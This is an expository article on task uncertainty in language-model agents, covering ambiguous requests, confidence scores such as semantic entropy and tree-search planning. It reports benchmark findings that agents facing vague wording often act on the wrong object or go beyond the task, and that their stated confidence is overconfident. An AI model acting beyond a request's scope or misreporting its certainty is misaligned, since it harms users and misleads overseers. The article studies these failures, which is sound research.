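# How AI agents handle uncertainty about what their task is

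## Two kinds of uncertainty: what will happen and what is wanted

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and receives a score for the result. Most agents that researchers now study are built around a large language model, with software that lets it search, run programs and record what it has done. In *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) illustrate how an agent differs from a language model alone: the model can describe how to book an air ticket, while the agent goes to the airline's website, fills in the forms and pays.

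An agent booking a flight may not know whether the payment will go through. This is outcome uncertainty, which is doubt about what will happen if the agent acts, taking the goal as known. The agent may also not know whether the user, who asked for "a cheap flight on Friday", would accept a six-hour layover to save forty euros. This is task uncertainty, which is doubt about what the agent is supposed to achieve, or within what limits. Trying the card again may settle whether it works, but it won't show whether the user would accept the layover.

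Most methods for planning, exploring and self-improvement deal with uncertainty about outcomes and take the task as given, partly because of the mathematics they share.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual model of an agent's problem is the Markov decision process. A state describes the agent's situation, and an action is something the agent can do in it. Transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance does not depend on anything earlier. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and solving the problem means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

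When the agent sees only part of the state, the process is partially observable. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, treats full observability as a special case. Language-model agents rarely see everything that matters (the contents of a company's database, for example), so in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) the policy chooses each action based on the whole history of observations and actions.

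In this model, actions can fail, the state can be hidden, and an agent that learns by trial and error may not know the transition probabilities or even the rewards at first. But the reward the environment gives is correct by definition. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), for instance, the agent receives a goal as text at the start and a single reward at the end if it completed the task. That set-up does not represent the possibility that the text, the test for completion and what somebody wanted could differ.

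Uncertainty about what the user wants looks easy to add to the model on paper. The reward becomes r(s, a, g), where g is the goal the user has in mind, and the agent holds a belief over goals, which is a probability for each g it considers possible. Formally, g is just another hidden part of the state, which the partially observable model already covers. In practice, an agent can check the state of files and databases by reading them, but it learns about g mostly from what people say, correct and complain about, and complaints often come after the agent has acted.

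### The old reports

Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up the old reports". The agent considers two interpretations, or readings, of the request, each with its own standard of success. It gives probability 0.6 to "delete them" and 0.4 to "archive them".

| Action | User wanted deletion (0.6) | User wanted archiving (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −50 |
| Archive | +4 | +10 |

Archiving files that the user wanted gone leaves some clutter. Deleting files that the user wanted to keep destroys them, which is why that outcome has a value of −50. Each action executes correctly 95% of the time.

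An agent that follows the likelier reading deletes the reports, and the probability that this is what the user wanted and that the deletion succeeds is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The agent is 0.95 confident that the deletion will succeed, and that confidence is accurate. Most of the remaining 0.43 comes from runs in which the agent successfully deletes reports that it should have archived, which have probability 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. Making the delete command perfectly reliable would raise the probability of doing what the user wanted only from 0.57 to 0.60.

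The payoffs matter as well as the probabilities. Setting execution failures aside, deleting has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14, and archiving has 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4. The likelier reading therefore points to the worse action. (Whether the agent should put a question to the user first is a further calculation, which also has to count the cost of asking.)

Real agents seldom have exact probabilities to work with, but some researchers have begun to ask them for a separate estimate of each kind of uncertainty. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent report an "action confidence", which assumes its current understanding of the task is correct, and a "request uncertainty", which estimates whether the user has fully specified the goal. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may report low confidence because the shop sells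 hundreds of similar shirts or because the user gave no size or colour. A single confidence score doesn't separate these cases, although the agent should choose carefully in the first and ask the user a question in the second.

This separation is still unusual. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) expresses the total uncertainty of an agent's run as a term for the task specification and the user's opening query, plus a term for each action and each observation that follows. The paper finds that most existing work on language models drops the first term and measures only the uncertainty of the answer given the question. It splits that first term into uncertainty about the task and uncertainty about how a user with that task would phrase the query. An agent has to work in the opposite direction, inferring the task from the phrasing.

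### Four ways a task can be unclear

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that when people make requests, they tend to omit what seems obvious to them, so a task can be ill-posed even for an assistant that can carry out every reading of it. The reports agent is in that position, since it can delete and archive equally well.

"Clean up" is unclear because it has several valid readings. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with deliberate gaps in their instructions, calls this semantic ambiguity: each interpretation leads to a different but potentially complete answer. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks much like the reports example. It covered 69 families of software maintenance tasks, such as deleting stale branches or clearing caches, and varied the wording from fully explicit to phrases like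 "the old one" that matched several objects. Across five pairings of agent and model, the agent touched the wrong object or went further than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. The experimenters had switched off step-by-step confirmation and included many very vague instructions, so these are not error rates for ordinary office work, but they do show that agents facing such wording often pick a reading and proceed.

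A request can also lack information the agent needs. "Old" might mean older than a year or older than last week's audit, and if the user gives no date, the agent cannot work one out from the request. This is underspecification in the strict sense, though many authors also use the word for ambiguity. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. It tested five models in four harnesses (the software that assembles a model's context and runs its tools) on 48 tasks, each written in a complete version and in versions whose goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, 25.0% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with a missing goal. Missing context or constraints also lowered success more than ambiguous ones did. In some of the unfinished runs, however, the agent sensibly stopped to ask a question, and the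 experiment supplied no reply.

A task can go wrong even when its wording is clear, if the agent works for a score that departs from what the user wants. The score it receives is the proxy reward, and the score that would track the user's wishes is the intended reward, which the agent usually cannot observe. If the reports agent earned points for disk space freed, deletion would always score higher than archiving, whatever the user wanted. Task completion is a common proxy reward. When Huang and colleagues removed the constraints from their instructions, the completion rate was 77.5%, slightly higher than with full instructions, but the share of runs that both completed the task and respected the constraints fell to zero. A developer who tracked only the completion rate would have missed that drop. The drop is little evidence that the agents were reckless, because nobody had told them the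 constraints.

Finally, the request may be misconceived, most simply because it rests on a mistake. The user may want the old reports deleted because the disk is full, when a runaway log file is filling it. Software projects often receive requests like this. *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports* (2026) sorts bug reports that describe no bug in the project's current code: the user has a wrong setting, the fault is in someone else's component, or a newer release has already fixed it. In all these cases, the request "Fix this bug" is clear, but changing the project's code would be the wrong response.

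A request can also be misconceived because the person making it has not yet decided what they want. In an invented case from *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), a manager asks a colleague to "look into the Henderson account" by Friday, and the colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager replies that this is not it but cannot say what would be. Over two more exchanges, the manager changes the request to a call to the client and then to a short summary for a meeting. The reports example assumes that the user has either deletion or archiving in mind, and its probabilities for those two options add up to one. That assumption fails for the full disk, where the right task is missing from the list, and for the Henderson account, where the manager has not yet settled on a task that probabilities could describe.

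### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Much of the research on language models uses an older distinction from statistics, between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) comes from chance in the process itself, while epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) comes from ignorance about the process. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a widely used introduction. The standard example of aleatoric uncertainty is a fair coin, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also uses. No further data will improve a forecast of 50% heads. If the coin might be biased, there is also epistemic uncertainty, which more tosses will reduce.

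A common formula splits the entropy H of a prediction y, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, over the model settings θ that still seem plausible given the input x:

$$H(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(y \mid \theta, x)\big] + I(y; \theta \mid x)$$

The expectation term is the aleatoric uncertainty, which is what would remain, on average, if one knew the right settings. The mutual information term I is the epistemic uncertainty, and it measures how much predictions differ across the plausible settings.

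These terms cut across the distinction between outcome and task uncertainty. The 5% chance that a delete command fails could come from random network faults, which are aleatoric, or from a file permission that the agent has not checked, which is epistemic. The 0.4 on archiving is harder to classify, and Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) use this difficulty in *Position* to argue against the aleatoric-epistemic division as a whole.

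Kirchhof and colleagues first argue that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict even before any conversation takes place. Suppose a model has narrowed a coin down to two possibilities, always heads or always tails. By the formula above, its epistemic uncertainty is as large as it can be, since the two candidates disagree completely. Other researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how many candidates remain, which makes it close to zero here, since only two are left. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

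Kirchhof and colleagues then let the system ask questions. Given only the conversation so far, even a perfect predictor would be unsure of the answer, so the uncertainty is irreducible and therefore aleatoric. On this view, a follow-up question does not reduce it, because the reply creates a longer input with its own uncertainty. But it is equally valid to call the uncertainty reducible, and therefore epistemic, because the system could ask. To resolve this, they draw on two engineers, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who wrote in 2009 that such uncertainty is epistemic until the inquirer stops inquiring and aleatoric afterwards, unless a new question comes up. The label then depends on what someone intends to do about the uncertainty. The uncertainty behind the 0.4 on archiving would be epistemic at noon, when the user is at her desk and the system can ask her, but aleatoric at three in the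 morning, when she is not there to answer.

In place of the old pair, Kirchhof and colleagues propose to treat underspecification as a source of uncertainty in its own right. If t ranges over the tasks a user might have in mind, a system's prediction is a mixture over them:

$$P(y \mid x) = \int P(y \mid t)\, P(t \mid x)\, dt$$

In the reports example, t has two values, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. The paper adds a second form for missing context, with the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", which has different answers in different countries. According to the paper, more training cannot remove such uncertainty, because it arises when a user provides too little information. That seems right, although training could teach an agent what people in a given office usually mean by "clean up" and so improve the 0.6 estimate. It still could not tell the agent what this user meant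 today.

*Position* also presents the case against its own thesis and concedes much of it. The two terms remain useful while a model is in training, especially in active learning, where the developer chooses which examples to label next. It helps to know whether the model errs because it lacks knowledge or because the data are noisy. The terms also serve as shorthand for the intention behind a method, provided that writers define them each time. In these uses, everyone knows in advance what might reduce the uncertainty, namely more data or a better model. An agent has other means, such as opening a file or writing to the user. Its steps also depend on one another, whereas many classical methods assume independent data, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

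Later work mostly keeps the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" but defines them relative to the means available for reducing uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the formula's epistemic term can differ completely from the part of the uncertainty that more training data removes. In his example, a hidden bit decides the answer to one question, but all the training data concern another question that the bit doesn't affect. Even a million more examples of the same sort would not reduce the uncertainty, though a single observation of the right kind would remove it. A user's private intention is much like that bit. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, define epistemic uncertainty as whatever an available experiment can reduce, and they count a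 question to the user as an experiment. They also point out that an earlier method classes ambiguity as aleatoric, and hence irreducible, while recommending that the system reduce it by asking.

*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected error of a prediction into three parts, one of them for unclear requests. Specification uncertainty is the amount by which the best possible prediction would improve if the user's intent were known, and the remedy is to ask. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's own shortcomings, and the remedy is a better model. Residual aleatoric uncertainty would remain after both remedies, and the only way to avoid it is to decline to answer. In tests with deliberately vague questions, the specification term distinguished vague questions from clear ones with a score of 0.77 to 0.79,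 where 0.5 is chance, while the other two terms stayed below 0.58. On a set of naturally ambiguous questions, the specification term scored only 0.60 to 0.67.

In the reports example, the agent is predicting which action the user wants. Once it knows the user's intent, nothing remains to predict, so if its probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are accurate, all of the uncertainty is specification uncertainty. It comes to 0.97 bits out of a possible 1. This figure depends only on the probabilities, so it would still be 0.97 if the penalty for a mistaken deletion were one point instead of fifty.

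## Confidence scores and why they miss a misread task

The reports example used known probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but developers usually have only a confidence score. This is a number, computed from a language model's output, that estimates how likely an answer, an action or a whole run is to be right. Many methods instead compute an uncertainty score, where a higher number means the output is more likely to be wrong. The main kinds of score are based on the probabilities the model assigns to its words, the agreement among several of its answers, or the model's own statement of how sure it is.

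### How the scores are computed

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives p(y | x), the probability of answer y to input x. The simplest uncertainty score is −log p(y | x), which is zero for an answer the model was certain to give and rises as the answer becomes less likely. Long answers get higher scores because they contain more tokens, so some variants divide by the length. These scores require no generation beyond the answer itself, but Oh and colleagues point out that most leading models do not consistently provide the probabilities.

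Agreement scores can be computed from the model's text alone. The developer asks the model the same question M times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and a second model judges which answers mean the same thing. One score counts the distinct meanings, and another averages how much each answer differs from the rest. The model has to produce M answers instead of one, which becomes impractical when each answer takes an agent fifty steps.

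Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, combines the two ideas. It puts answers that imply each other, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", into one group, and then measures how spread out the groups are:

$$U = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|C_k|}{M} \log \hat{p}_k$$

Here K is the number of groups, |C_k| is the number of samples in group k, and p̂_k is the probability of that group. The method calculates p̂_k by adding up the probabilities of the answers in the group. If the model's provider doesn't provide those probabilities, the method can use the group's share of the samples, |C_k|/M, instead.

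To get a stated confidence, the developer shows the model its own answer and asks for the probability that the answer is correct. This takes little compute and works with any model, but no theory links the stated probability to how often the model is right.

Researchers judge all these scores in two ways. A score is calibrated if answers given with confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time. It ranks well if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Lin and colleagues note that a score can meet one standard without meeting the other. For example, an agent that succeeds in half of its runs and always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't show which runs failed.

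### Ten samples with one reading

Suppose a developer samples the reports agent's plan ten times, and six plans delete the reports while four archive them. The semantic entropy is 0.97 bits, the same as the specification uncertainty in the original example. The developer would then have good reason to make the agent stop and ask.

Now suppose all ten plans are to delete the reports. Some use the word "remove" and others use "erase", but they mean the same thing, so they form one group with a share of 1. The entropy is −1 × log 1 = 0, the lowest possible score. If the user wanted the reports archived, all ten plans are still wrong.

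The calculation is correct about the model's preference. A model that gave deletion a probability of 0.6 would produce ten deletions in a row only 0.6% of the time, whereas a model that gave it 0.95 would do so about 60% of the time. Ten deletions out of ten are therefore good evidence that the model strongly favours deletion, but very weak evidence about what this user wants, because users who want archiving type the same words. Taking a hundred samples would only measure the model's preference more precisely.

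The other families of confidence scores also miss the misreading. Token probability is high because the model was nearly certain to write "delete", and a model that has overlooked the second reading has no reason to state low confidence. LHAW likewise found that agents can converge on an unintended task. Methods that train a model on its own majority answer would reinforce a shared misreading.

### Tests with ambiguous questions

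The example assumes that models settle on one reading. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested how often they do, and what their confidence scores look like when they do. The researchers built 539 sets of three matched questions. The first question in each set has a single right answer. The second accepts any of several answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third is ambiguous because it lacks a key detail. For instance, it might ask about a language spoken in "that region" without naming the region. GPT-5 drafted the questions and graduate students checked them. The ambiguous questions were the hardest to produce. The students edited 218 of the 592 drafts and rejected 26, often because GPT-5 had removed too much or too little context.

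Five models answered the questions, and the researchers computed 16 confidence measures for each answer. For ambiguous questions, only a request for clarification counted as correct. For each measure, the researchers discarded the most uncertain answers first and tracked the quality of the rest. The rejection score is 0 if this works no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 if it works as well as discarding the wrong answers first. The table gives the rejection scores for four of the measures, averaged over the five models.

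| Method | Clear questions | Clear and ambiguous questions | Several valid answers | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.438 | 0.417 | 0.415 |
| Disagreement among samples | 0.511 | 0.358 | 0.386 | 0.320 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.444 | 0.429 | 0.425 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.422 | 0.262 | 0.319 |

Adding ambiguous questions lowered the average for all 16 methods. The scores still beat random rejection, so they reflect some ambiguity, but they lose about a quarter to a third of their value in these four cases.

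Questions with several valid answers also lower the rejection score, because they raise a model's uncertainty even when its answers are correct. If eight animals are equally good answers to a question about desert wildlife, a model that can give all eight assigns each a probability of 1/8. Its uncertainty is then 3 bits, although any of those answers would be right. Ambiguity has the opposite effect on uncertainty. Models picked one interpretation and answered consistently, so they were less uncertain on ambiguous questions than on clear questions they got wrong. A threshold set to catch ordinary mistakes would therefore let many misreadings through and block some correct answers.

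Three of the five models never asked for clarification, and the highest rate was 3.5%, for Llama-3.1-8b. The prompt probably contributed, since it told the models to provide only the answer, in one sentence. The questions were trivia, edited so that no interpretation was clearly more likely than the others. Office requests, by contrast, often have a more likely interpretation, and a model that chooses it will sometimes be right.

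Stated confidence varied most between models. For GPT-4.1, it was by far the best score on clear questions, at 0.855, but it fell to 0.305 when ambiguous questions were added. For Llama-3.3-70b and Qwen-2.5-14b, however, it was the best of all 16 methods on that mixture. In a smaller test on two newer reasoning models, stated confidence fell from 0.625 to 0.577 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.478 to 0.387 for GPT-5.6. The strongest agreement score for each model fell much further, from 0.745 to 0.435 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.623 to 0.202 for GPT-5.6. For some models, stated confidence can evidently indicate that a question is unclear even when their answers to it agree.

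### Why a prediction cannot reveal its own error

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why the usual scores work on clear questions and fail on others. Let p* be the true distribution over answers and p the model's prediction. The model's expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{CE}(p^*, p) = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy H(p*) measures the spread of the true distribution p*. The divergence KL(p* ‖ p) measures how far the prediction p is from p*, and a confidence score should detect this gap.

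When a question has one right answer, H(p*) is zero and the divergence is −log of the probability the model assigned to that answer. A spread-out prediction is therefore poor, because it gives no answer a high probability, including the right one. A concentrated prediction is usually good if the model's average loss is low.

A model's confidence no longer indicates its error when the truth may itself be spread over several answers. Tomov and colleagues prove that any prediction over K answers has zero error if the truth matches it, and an error of at least log K if the only right answer is the one the model considered least likely. In the reports example, a prediction of 0.6 for deletion and 0.4 for archiving is perfect if 60% of such users want deletion. For a user who certainly wants archiving, its error is −log 0.4, or 1.32 bits. A formula that takes only the prediction as input gives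 the same score in both cases. Combining several models does not help, because their disagreement may match a real spread in the truth.

The theory was tested using estimates of the true answer distributions, based on how often facts occur together in text. The existing methods fell to near-random performance on questions with several right answers.

They deliberately set aside requests that a clarifying question could settle, and study cases such as the choice among several suitable drugs for type 2 diabetes. A misread request differs from these, since a particular user usually does want one thing. Their guarantee for clear questions therefore applies, but ambiguity makes it much weaker. In simplified form, it reads

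$$\Pr(\text{small error} \mid \text{low entropy}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\bar{L}}{-\log(1-\gamma)\,\Pr(\text{low entropy})}$$

where L̄ is the model's average loss and γ is the confidence that low entropy implies. Suppose that a model always gives deletion a probability of 0.99, while 40% of users want archiving. Its average loss, in natural logarithms, is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 4.61 = 1.85. The guarantee is then 1 − 1.85/4.61, or about 0.60, which is just the share of users who wanted deletion. The model's 99% confidence adds nothing to it.

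Confidence scores predict errors somewhat better when combined with separate information about ambiguity. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that high uncertainty is associated with a high error rate on unambiguous questions, but that the error rate on ambiguous questions is similar whether uncertainty is high or low. They therefore trained separate error predictors for the two kinds of question, and in another version adjusted the score by the probability that the question is ambiguous. For individual scores, the gain in the rejection measure on standard datasets exceeded 0.10 on the scale used above.

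Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tested how well various signals detect ambiguity. On one set of naturally ambiguous questions, six uncertainty scores reached only 0.54 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.71 to 0.73, but the activations had no such advantage on a second dataset. The experiments also count an answer as correct if it fits any accepted interpretation, so they show that the improved predictor is better at catching factual errors but don't test whether it can detect when the model chose a reading the user didn't mean.

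### From one answer to a run of many steps

An agent's run contains many model outputs, and a developer who wants one number for the run has to combine them. Oh and colleagues show how the common methods relate to the full uncertainty of a chain of reasoning steps. If O₀ is the user's query and U(Aᵢ) is the uncertainty of step i given everything before it, then

$$U(O_0) + \sum_i U(A_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i U(A_i) \;\ge\; \max_i U(A_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i w_i\, U(A_i)$$

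where the weights wᵢ add up to one. Some methods add up the steps, some take the most uncertain step, and others take an average. All three drop the term for the query.

If the reports agent needs ten steps and each has an independent 0.99 probability of working, the probability that all ten work is about 0.90. The probability that the agent does what the user wanted is only about 0.54, because it may have misread the task. Looking for the weakest step would not expose a misreading, because every step is sound given the wrong reading.

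Multiplying the confidence scores of each step can give the wrong score for the whole run, even when the task is clear. In an example from Lin and colleagues, one coin toss decides whether both steps of a run succeed. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated. The product is 0.25, yet the run succeeds half the time. If the second step succeeds only when the first fails, the product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds. A misreading is a similar shared cause, but it is harder to spot because people usually label a step as a success or failure by its local goal. The step "delete the selected files" counts as a success once the files are gone, even if the agent misread the task.

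A combined score can also look informative when it only reflects the length of the run. Matsnev took the geometric mean of an agent's step confidences on simulated household chores and found that it separated successful runs from failed ones with a score of 0.90 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. Replacing the confidences with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94, and using one divided by the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99. Failed runs were longer, which accounted for most or all of the combined score's apparent predictive value.

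The scores often predict failure poorly on realistic tasks. Oh and colleagues tested token-based scores and stated confidence on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations with a simulated user. The results ranged from 0.58 to 0.69 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.47 to 0.66 for Kimi-K2.5. They also warn that stated confidence becomes inflated as the record of the run grows. In the telecom tasks, measured uncertainty even fell more sharply late in failed runs than late in successful ones. Lin and colleagues followed four models over runs of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat predicting from the step number alone. Averaging over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run.

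Both of these 2026 surveys of agent uncertainty discuss the user's request, but neither measures uncertainty about it. Oh and colleagues include the query in their formula, but their experiments average only the uncertainty of the agent's actions. Lin and colleagues list "underspecified user instruction with several valid readings" among the sources of uncertainty, recommend asking for clarification, and review methods for doing so. They classify this source as aleatoric, along with random noise, and their definition of calibration compares confidence with a success label that the task supplies. A calibrated score therefore has to account for possible misreadings if the label reflects what the user wanted, but not if it reflects one official reading of the instructions.

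### A separate score for the request

Matsnev's method, mentioned earlier for its two estimates, puts the missing term back by asking the model for it. At each step, a single call to the model produces the following, in order:

1. its reasoning about the current situation;
2. a request uncertainty u between 0 and 1, with an explanation;
3. a proposed action;
4. an action confidence c between 0 and 1, with an explanation.

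In the prompt, u = 0 means the goal has exactly one correct interpretation, u = 0.5 means it leaves open something the user probably has a preference about, and u = 1 means it lacks critical details. If u is at least 0.5, the agent asks for clarification instead of taking the proposed action. The model gives u before it names an action, so that it assesses the goal before committing to one. Both scores and their explanations stay in the agent's history, so later steps can use them.

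Matsnev tested this on a simulated online shop and on the household chores, with five models and about 100 tasks for each combination of model, method and benchmark. He made half of the tasks underspecified by removing details such as colour and material or by turning an instruction into "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked about such a task received the full goal and carried on. He compared the method with two prompts that request a single confidence score, one of which keeps past scores in the history. Both also told the agent to ask for clarification if the goal was ambiguous.

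His main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the tasks the agent asked about that were underspecified) with recall (the share of the underspecified tasks that it asked about). On the household tasks, the two-score method averaged 0.68 across models, compared with 0.39 and 0.50 for the single-score prompts. On the shopping tasks, it averaged 0.46, compared with 0.18 and 0.21.

Since half of the tasks were underspecified, an agent that asked every time would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The method's average F1 on the household tasks is barely higher than that, and on the shopping tasks only one of the five models, GLM-4.7, beats it. Accuracy is more informative, because asking every time would score only 0.5. The method's average accuracy was 0.68 on the household tasks, a modest gain, and 0.49 on the shopping tasks, no better than chance.

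On the household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of the underspecified goals and was rarely wrong to ask. On the shopping tasks, it asked on only 10.5% of them, for an F1 of 0.151. "Put a mug somewhere" obviously leaves out the location, whereas a request for a shirt under a certain price looks complete, and many products in the shop satisfy it. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 hardly changed the average F1, and raising it to 0.75 reduced it considerably on both benchmarks.

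The extra questions did not help the agents finish more tasks. Averaged over five benchmarks and all models, the success rate was 28.6% with the simplest prompt, 27.8% when past confidence stayed in the history, and 27.0% with both scores. Matsnev calls this capability dilution. In runs that failed only under the new method, he often found long deliberation about whether the goal was complete, followed by a cursory argument for the action. The explanation is plausible, but the overall drop is small enough to be chance. With roughly 2,500 runs per method, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points if the runs are independent. GPT-5.1's fall from 32.1% to 19.2% on simulated websites is harder to attribute to chance.

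Overconfidence persisted under every prompt. For GPT-5.1, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, depending on the method and benchmark. Part of that gap arises because the score c covers only the next action, given the agent's reading of the goal, whereas the success rate counts whole runs, including any in which the agent misread the goal. Matsnev concludes that the scores can help rank runs but need recalibration before anyone treats them as probabilities.

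That limits what an agent can do with them. With the payoffs in the reports example, deleting is better than archiving only if the probability that the user wants deletion is above 0.91. An agent that puts this probability at 0.95 when the correct figure is 0.6 will delete the reports.

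## Planning: searching harder for a goal that may be wrong

An agent can plan by estimating how several courses of action would turn out and carrying out the best one. *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) defines a planning problem by its possible states, the available actions, the transitions between states, the initial state and a set of goal states. A solution is any sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state. The goal states come with the problem and are "aligned with user goals", so the planner does not have to work out what the user wants.

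### Monte Carlo tree search

Many planners for language-model agents use Monte Carlo tree search, which became famous as part of the Go program AlphaGo. It builds a tree whose nodes are states and whose branches are actions. Each iteration has four phases:

1. Selection: starting from the current state, the search follows the most promising branches to the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds new nodes there.
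3. Simulation: it plays on from a new node to the end of the task, or to a step limit, and records the reward.
4. Backpropagation: it passes the result back along the path and updates the estimated value of each action on the way.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, give the usual rule for the selection phase, an upper-confidence formula:

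$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\left[Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}\,\right]$$

Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward of action a in state s. N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s, a) is the number of times the search took that action there, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. Suppose the search has passed through a state 100 times. It took action A 90 times, with an average reward of 0.7, and action B 10 times, with an average of 0.6. With c = 1, A scores 0.7 + 0.23 = 0.93 and B scores 0.6 + 0.68 = 1.28, so the search tries B next.

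Q is uncertain because it is estimated from a limited number of runs, each affected by chance. The square-root term represents that uncertainty and shrinks as the action is tried in more runs. The formula has no term for uncertainty about whether the reward is the right one. If the reports agent's reward is disk space freed, a thousand simulated runs will give a very precise estimate of how much space deletion frees, but no evidence about whether the user wanted the space.

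In a language-model agent, the model usually proposes the new branches, and it may also predict and judge the result of each action. *SYMPHONY* (Zhu, Tang and Yue, 2026) divides this work among several different models because a single model tends to propose much the same step each time. The model that evaluates a new node gives it a value Z and states a confidence C, and the search uses Z × (1 − E), where E is the entropy of C. This keeps about 80% of the value at a confidence of 0.95, but only 31% at 0.5. (Entropy is symmetrical, so a confidence of 0.05 also keeps 80%, which seems odd.) If the model misreads the task but still states high confidence, the discount barely reduces the value.

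### PlanU and actions that may fail

Ordinary tree search can go wrong even when the reward is right, if actions have random results. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two stocks. Stock A always earns 0.9, while stock B earns 1 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, for an expected profit of 0.6. RAP, an earlier planner that combines a language model with tree search, asks the model several times what an action will lead to and keeps only the most frequent answer. For stock B that answer is a profit of 1, so RAP prefers stock B even though it is worse on average.

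PlanU lets one action lead to several states. It also replaces the single number Q(s, a) with a distribution of returns, Z(s, a), which it stores as about fifty quantiles. (The 0.1 quantile, for example, is the return that the worst tenth of runs fall below.) All the quantiles of an action start at the probability the language model gives to that action, and each simulated run then moves them towards the returns the agent received. To choose an action, PlanU uses

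$$\mathrm{UCC}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[Z(s,a)] + c_1\,\frac{r_i(s)}{N(s,a)}$$

where r_i(s) is a curiosity bonus that measures how unfamiliar the state is. To compute it, PlanU trains one neural network to reproduce the output of another, whose random weights never change, on the states visited so far. The first network's error stays large on states unlike those. A text encoder first turns each description into a vector, so that "the person is right to the table" and "the table is left to the person" count as nearly the same state. Since r_i depends only on the state, it controls how strongly the search favours less-tried actions there.

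The default formula uses only the mean of the distribution. Deng and colleagues also tried adding a term for its spread, but the mean alone was generally best or second best. They credit the distribution with making learning more stable. On the harder of two simulated cooking tasks, PlanU found the best plan only with both the distribution and the curiosity bonus.

The main test was Blocksworld, in which an agent stacks coloured blocks in a given order. Deng and colleagues made each action fail 20% of the time. The table shows success rates with GPT-4.1, grouped by the minimum number of steps needed to solve the task. In the first row, the model simply reasons in writing before it acts.

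| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.541 | 0.382 | 0.221 | 0.063 |
| RAP | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.341 | 0.231 |
| PlanU | 1.000 | 0.821 | 0.648 | 0.392 |

The gains on six-step tasks were similar with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although PlanU and RAP tied on eight-step tasks with one small model. The evidence from more realistic settings is more limited. On 45 travel-planning tasks with random delays, PlanU completed 37.8%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. On ten shopping tasks, PlanU fully succeeded on five, and the best earlier method succeeded on three.

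PlanU also learns its values by acting in the environment, which suits a simulator that the experimenters can reset after every run. An agent working on a user's real files has no such reset, so it cannot delete the same reports repeatedly to estimate the return.

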